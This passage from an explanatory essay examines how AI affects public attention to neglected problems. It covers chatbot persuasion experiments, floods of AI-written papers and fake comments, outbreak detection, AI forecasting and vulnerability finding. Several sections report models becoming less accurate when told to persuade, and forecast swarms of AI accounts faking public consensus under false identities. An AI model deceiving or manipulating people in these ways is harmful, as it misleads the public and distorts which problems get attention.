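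The related problems would come from a fixed list of twelve, including kidney failure, air pollution and engineered pandemics. For each person in the second group, the software would draw six of the twelve at random and mention the others only if asked. If people named the drawn problems more often than the undrawn ones, the mentions must have caused the difference, rather than a general effect of using a more talkative chatbot. The instruction would have to treat every problem alike, or the trial would become a test of deliberate persuasion.

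The trial would need to be large. Suppose 5% of the ordinary group name one of the twelve problems at the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group. If only half the participants have a conversation where a listed problem is relevant, the average rise would be one percentage point instead of two, and the researchers would need about 8,200 people in each group, or roughly 25,000 in all. That is fewer than took part in the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020.

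Participants should also rank the twelve problems, so that the researchers could compare each ranking with expected harm and see whether priorities improved or merely changed. For pandemics and other catastrophic risks, the researchers would have to make the comparison twice, once with the specialists' probabilities and once with the superforecasters'. With participants' permission, the researchers could also count visits to news sites, which would provide the missing evidence on lost traffic.

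Researchers would have to assign entire towns to learn what happens when a whole community gets its priorities from the same model. If they assigned individuals, the participants' friends and local newspapers would carry on as before.

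## How AI persuasion and mass-produced content can divert attention

Whoever runs a chatbot can instruct it to argue for a cause, and the same software can write thousands of letters, posts or papers in an afternoon. Persuasion works on one person at a time, while mass-produced text fills a shared channel, such as an inbox or a website, until readers no longer get to other subjects. Mass-produced text is the more direct threat to attention, but researchers have measured persuasion far more carefully.

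### Changing minds in nine minutes

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

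The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. With extra training, the effect of one model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, so a propagandist wouldn't need a big company's help.

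Making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the share for the newer of two GPT-4o versions fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations using that combination contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

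The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts about bus fares runs out of accurate ones.

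People's views of presidential candidates are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot before the 2024 election. Those who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot ended up about 3 points out of 100 closer to Donald Trump than those who talked with a pro-Harris one. The share intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 after a pro-Trump one. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

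About a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month, or a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their old view. By then the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, probably because few people had firm views on it. Neglected problems are also unfamiliar, so opinions about them may be just as easy to shift.

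Experiments disagree on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a very large sample, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so conversation probably helps. Both studies suggest that tailoring adds little.

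These models are all old now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared newer AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write about social issues while software suggested sentence endings that always favoured one side. In two experiments with 2,582 people, the writers' attitudes moved towards that side, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about bias made little difference. The half-point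 figure comes from a survey after the writing task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

### Opinions and priorities

These experiments measured what people think about an issue or a candidate, not how high the issue ranks among their priorities. Before the conversation, Lin and colleagues asked many of their participants to pick the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and used the answer to write the chatbot's instructions, but they didn't ask again afterwards. If those conversations affected priorities at all, they may have reinforced the existing ones, since the conversations were about issues people had already put first.

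In the New Haven experiments, extra television stories changed what people considered important. A nine-minute persuasive conversation with a chatbot might do the same, whichever side the chatbot argues for.

Writing assistants could affect priorities more directly by suggesting topics. If someone starts a letter to a councillor with "I am worried about", the software could suggest "crime" far more often than "lead pipes". The experiments don't show how well this would work, because participants already had a topic.

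### When writing costs less than reading

Flooding a channel with reports can divert attention without changing anyone's mind. Writing a report used to take much longer than reading it, which limited how many people wrote. AI has removed most of the work of writing, but judging a report carefully takes a person as long as before.

Suppose it takes *c* minutes to check one item, and a share *p* of the items are worth reading. Finding a good one then takes *c/p* minutes on average. If each check takes 10 minutes and half the items are good, that is 20 minutes. If the number of bad items rises tenfold while the number of good ones stays the same, only one item in 11 is good, and finding it takes 110 minutes. A reader with two hours to spare now finds about one good item instead of six.

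The website arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal's peer review, has had such a surge. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

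On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years. We can't tell from one month how many papers would have arrived without the cap. But a limit per person does little to reduce the total if more people are submitting. At two papers each, only about 21,000 submitters could produce that many. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit.

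Gault (2026) calls the surge "AI slop", but some of the extra papers are presumably good, since AI also speeds up real research. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science posted on the site depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. But even good papers compete for attention. If scientists read as many papers as they did two years ago, the average paper now gets half as many readers.

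Measures against mass-produced papers can also divert attention. SocArXiv, a preprint site for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators. Its director lists theories about the future of AI among the rejected subjects (Cohen, 2026), so a careful paper on the danger of losing control of AI would have been turned away along with the mass-produced ones. arXiv had already introduced a narrower rule requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review first. The Decoder reports that many of the submitted reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies.

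Readers without such rules are likely to rely on names they know. Whether newsrooms used a press release already depended more on its sender than on its topic, and a larger volume of submissions gives editors another reason to favor familiar senders. This puts an unknown resident who writes in about a polluted well at a disadvantage.

### Fake crowds

Governments and companies were filling shared channels with content long before language models existed. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts the researchers examined praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics, and these posts came in bursts, often when protests seemed possible. This is good evidence of an attempt to divert attention, but the study didn't measure whether people thought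 less about their complaints.

At 50 words each, 448 million posts would come to about 22 billion words. If a language model could write a million words for a dollar, writing all the posts would cost about $22,000. The expensive parts would then be getting accounts that look real and an audience that reads the posts.

American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and this process is easy to flood with fake comments. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million for the other side. Neither used modern language models. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a health programme in Idaho as a test,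 and later withdrew them. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

There is less evidence about what AI has added since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. But in May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, and said that they did not appear to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. OpenAI was reporting on misuse of its own product, and its models have improved greatly since.

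Larger effects are still forecasts. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in 2025 of "swarms" of AI accounts that could maintain false identities for months, join online communities and fake a consensus with little human help. Such accounts could also make a minor problem look like the public's main worry, which could start an availability cascade.

### Limits on propaganda

Text that is easy to produce won't necessarily be read. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that people may not choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey. If 2% of voters had such a conversation and moved by 9.4 points, the shift in average opinion would be about 0.2 points at first and less than 0.1 points a month later. On feeds that rank posts by engagement, few people will see posts that get no reactions, even if there are a million of them. Mass-produced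 content does more damage where someone has to look at every item, as moderators and officials often do.

This limit mainly restricts outsiders who have to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that biased its own chatbot would have an audience immediately.

Distrust also limits propaganda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. But warnings did not protect users of the writing assistants, perhaps because a suggested phrase doesn't look like an argument.

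Some researchers also think propaganda mostly satisfies an existing demand. According to MediaWell, psychologists still disagree about whether misinformation causes mistrust and polarisation or is a symptom of them. If it is mainly a symptom, producing more of it will change few minds.

Sceptics can also point out that both sides have the same tools, and Vargiu and Nai note that people in real politics hear many competing messages. This is a good reason to expect smaller effects on opinion but not on attention, because opposing messages on one subject all draw attention to it.

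Suppose a town council gets 100 letters about a new stadium, half of them in favour and half against, and 25 about a library with a dangerous roof. Each side of the stadium dispute then uses AI to send 2,000 more. The stadium letters are still evenly split, but the share of letters about the library has fallen from 20% to 0.6%. Similarly, the two largest batches of fake comments on internet regulation took opposite sides and were nearly equal in size, but together they added 16 million comments to sort through.

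### What would settle it

To test persuasion, researchers could repeat Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment and ask participants Gallup's open question a month later. With the same number of participants split evenly among 15 policy areas, they could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 5.9% in the share naming a given area.

Flooding is harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign some arXiv fields to receive far more papers. But they can compare fields that have grown at different rates. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions only doubled. If flooding pushes readers towards familiar names, papers by unknown authors should have lost more of their share of readers in AI than in slower-growing fields.

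Social media companies could publish how many people saw posts from fake accounts before the accounts were removed, since the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of their reach. Government agencies could run an experiment by requiring identity checks for people who comment on a random selection of proposed rules. Independent reviewers could then read a sample of the genuine comments and count how many of the serious problems raised in them got an answer from officials.

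## How AI can help find and rank neglected problems

AI can find 25 letters about the library's dangerous roof among 2,000 about a stadium, even if AI wrote the 2,000. Once a neglected problem is found, someone still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, rank the problem against others, get people to accept the ranking, and persuade somebody to act. AI is much better at some of these steps than others, and improving one step helps little if the next one doesn't happen.

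### Noticing an outbreak

Health agencies have used software to scan the world's news for years. The World Health Organization and the European Commission developed Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which gathers news stories, social media posts and official notices and sorts them partly by machine learning. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (2026), Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues examined how Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, used EIOS. In two weeks of July 2023, a team there reported 20 possible health threats from abroad, 16 of which it found through EIOS.

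The 56 sources that the team followed on EIOS produced 1,138 articles in that time. A wider set of more than 1,000 sources produced 35,546, about 31 times as many, but was only slightly faster and more sensitive. Even if the wider set had caught all four threats that the team found elsewhere, it would have added about 8,600 articles to screen for each one. That was not feasible for the one officer who screened the articles every weekday morning. A language model could easily read them all, but people would still have to check whatever it flagged against official sources.

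Checking AI systems' outbreak alarms is a heavy burden because many are false. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* (LMICs are low- and middle-income countries) reports that only 20% to 45% of the alarms are real, so officials must investigate between two and five for each real outbreak. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* reports that one open-source system caught 83% of outbreaks, that 77% of its alarms were real, and that it typically gave about nine days' warning before official confirmation. But results depend heavily on the disease and on local records, and researchers have tested only about 14% of published models externally in poorer countries.

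The best-known success is BlueDot, a Canadian company that warned of COVID-19 nine days before the WHO's public statement in January 2020. WHO staff had already seen reports from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, at about the same time as BlueDot.

Responding nine days earlier can still be valuable. If cases double every three days, there are only an eighth as many to deal with. But in early 2020, many governments waited until March to take strong measures, so they lost far more than nine days.

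Better records may help as much as better software. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* describes a study in which ambulance call records revealed respiratory outbreaks about 18 days before investigators recognised them.

Comparing what people write about with records of harm would be more useful than scanning the news for sudden events, because newspapers hardly mention slow harms such as kidney failure. Our World in Data had to count keywords, but a language model could classify each article by subject, which would make it practical to calculate attention ratios for hundreds of problems every month.

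Scanning published research can also uncover neglected connections. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others described related blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. Language models can search millions of papers for similar connections, though many of the ones they suggest will not be useful.

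### Scoring a forecast

Once someone has noticed a problem, AI can estimate how likely the harm is. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that takes it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains. Researchers often grade its forecasts by the Brier score:

score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

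If the true probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero only if p equals q. Forecasters therefore get the best average score by giving their honest estimate.

### AI against the best human forecasters

AI now forecasts the answers to ordinary questions about the next few months roughly as accurately as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 would mean the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

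| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Results on ForecastBench, another test, are similar. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 on an index where higher is better. By July several systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so their score in the comparison is extrapolated.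 Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The Metaculus result matters more because it doesn't rely on a human score from two years ago.

For neglected problems, the low cost of AI forecasts may matter more than their accuracy. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, notes *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Prediction markets are cheaper to consult, but their users choose questions they enjoy betting on. Of the 914 questions that ForecastBench took from the betting site Polymarket, 468 were about sport and three were about health or biology, according to figures in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). An AI forecaster can just as readily be given questions about health, such as ones on kidney disease.

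It may be less accurate on the kidney question, however, because there is no crowd forecast to copy when nobody is watching a problem. Paleka and colleagues warn that models can score well by copying human forecasts they find online. In April, a Gemini model that saw the crowd's forecast but did no searching scored 75.6 on ForecastBench's market questions, just below the best AI system's 75.8.

### Rare catastrophes

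Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and a forecaster says 0.01%. That error makes the expected death toll ten times too low, but it adds just (0.001 − 0.0001)², or less than a millionth of a point, to the forecaster's average penalty. Forecasting 60% for a coin toss adds 0.01, over 12,000 times as much. A forecaster could therefore rank first while being very bad at judging how likely catastrophes are.

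Other scoring rules penalize such errors more heavily, but no rule can score a forecast until the outcome is known. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has an even chance of not happening for almost 700 years.

We can't use forecasters' accuracy on other questions to decide whose estimates of AI risk to believe, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about the danger from AI. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

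Forecasts of AI progress are particularly weak. Alexander reports that this summer the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, in 2026. AI has since solved one, so that forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most.

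Ranking problems by what attention would achieve also requires conditional forecasts, such as how much a problem's harm would fall if a government spent another billion on it. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real event such as a pandemic.

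### Sorting answers and finding agreement

Estimates of harm can be used to rank problems, but democracy also requires knowing which problems citizens would put first. AI can sort people's answers to open questions, which makes it cheaper to ask them. Napolitan News Service does this with Sensemaker, an open-source tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses the company's Gemini models to categorise and summarise text.

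Someone still has to choose the categories. In May, Napolitan News Service combined Iran with foreign policy and war. On its own, Iran would have tied with politics at 12%. With software, a pollster can sort the same answers in ten different ways, publish every result, and have people check a random sample. But this only measures salience more cheaply, and a neglected problem that 1% of people name will still be at 1% even if the answers are sorted perfectly.

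AI can also help people discuss what they disagree about. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the whole group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines those predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the first model revises it.

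In experiments by Tessler and colleagues with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is a modest advantage, but an AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once. The groups discussed policy questions, not which problems deserved attention. If only one member of a group knows about lead in the water pipes, a statement written to please everyone might leave it out. However, successful statements in the experiments did include dissenting views, so the lead might still be mentioned.

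In a larger trial in 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for the city's future and voted on each other's more than a million times. Jigsaw's software helped to sort the results. More than 2,000 ideas had at least 80% support. That much agreement is encouraging in a divided country, but people could support one idea without giving up another, so the city would still have to choose which of the 2,000 to pay for first.

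### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security shows what happens when AI makes finding problems cheap. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to look for security flaws in important software. By 2 November 2026 the project had 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by the security company VulnCheck:

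| Status in the public ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

About 4% of the findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn ones, were marked as fixed. The project had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

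Human attention is the bottleneck even before a report reaches the software's maintainers. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he confirmed six as low severity.

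The count of 217 makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger. Anthropic also added 4,613 of the ledger's entries after early September, so maintainers had at most two months to deal with them. But finding more flaws won't make maintainers work faster, and may slow them down.

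AI could relieve the bottleneck by writing the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from earlier this year to fix six serious flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the rest of the program worked. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

Security flaws are an easy case because someone is usually responsible for each one, engineers can test whether a repair works, and hardly anyone outside organised crime and espionage wants the flaw to stay. Air pollution is harder because it has many sources, and some of the people who would have to pay to reduce it will fight the attempt.

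### Whose weights?

Several researchers want to build AI tools that improve how people reason about public problems. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the development of tools that help people anticipate dangers and cooperate, instead of waiting for the market to supply them. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to check whether systems meet them. Alexander suggests giving automated forecasts of AI progress to AI policymakers and grantmakers.

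The designer of a truthful tool still has to decide what it should mention first. A chatbot could say only true things about street crime and never bring up kidney failure. Ranking the two requires weights for pain, early death and unlikely disasters, and the designer's choice of weights can determine the result. The four invented problems, which range from a disease of old age to a severe pandemic, rank in quite different orders under different measures of harm.

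A tool could therefore show how each problem ranks under many sets of weights. Among those four problems, road crashes rank second or third whether the measure is deaths, healthy years or expected loss. A government that can't decide which measure is right could still agree that road crashes deserve attention. The pandemic's rank would still depend on its disputed probability, but everyone could see that the disagreement was about that number.

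### Who would use such a tool?

Most people aren't looking to correct their priorities, and the market rewards other uses of AI forecasting. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. Profits like that will draw developers towards questions that people bet on, which don't include overlooked diseases.

The first users are also likely to be the people who need the tools least. Alexander expects people in AI safety to take forecasts seriously but thinks politicians are hard to convince. These early users could still help if they control grants, since a foundation can change its priorities without persuading voters. Editors are another promising audience. A monthly list of the gaps between a newspaper's coverage and local causes of death would take an editor five minutes to read, and any resulting coverage might reach thousands of readers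 who would never open a forecasting tool.

To reach everyone else, developers would probably have to put the information into chatbots that people already use. The companies running them would then choose the weights for millions of people.

### From a ranking to a budget

An accurate ranking may not change spending, because politicians still gain more votes from relief than from preparedness. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

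Better forecasts may help most where an institution has already agreed to act on them. In July 2020, a flood forecast for Bangladesh triggered the release of about $5 million from a United Nations emergency fund before the water peaked. Officials had agreed in advance which forecast would release the money and how the agencies would use it.

Such agreements can also fail. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds that would pay poor countries once an outbreak passed certain thresholds. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because the disease had not killed enough people in a second country. For COVID-19 they paid about $196 million, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already reached almost every country. Earlier detection would have made little difference, since the bonds paid only after enough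 people had died. An AI forecast could have triggered payment earlier, but investors would have had to accept the risk of paying for a false alarm.
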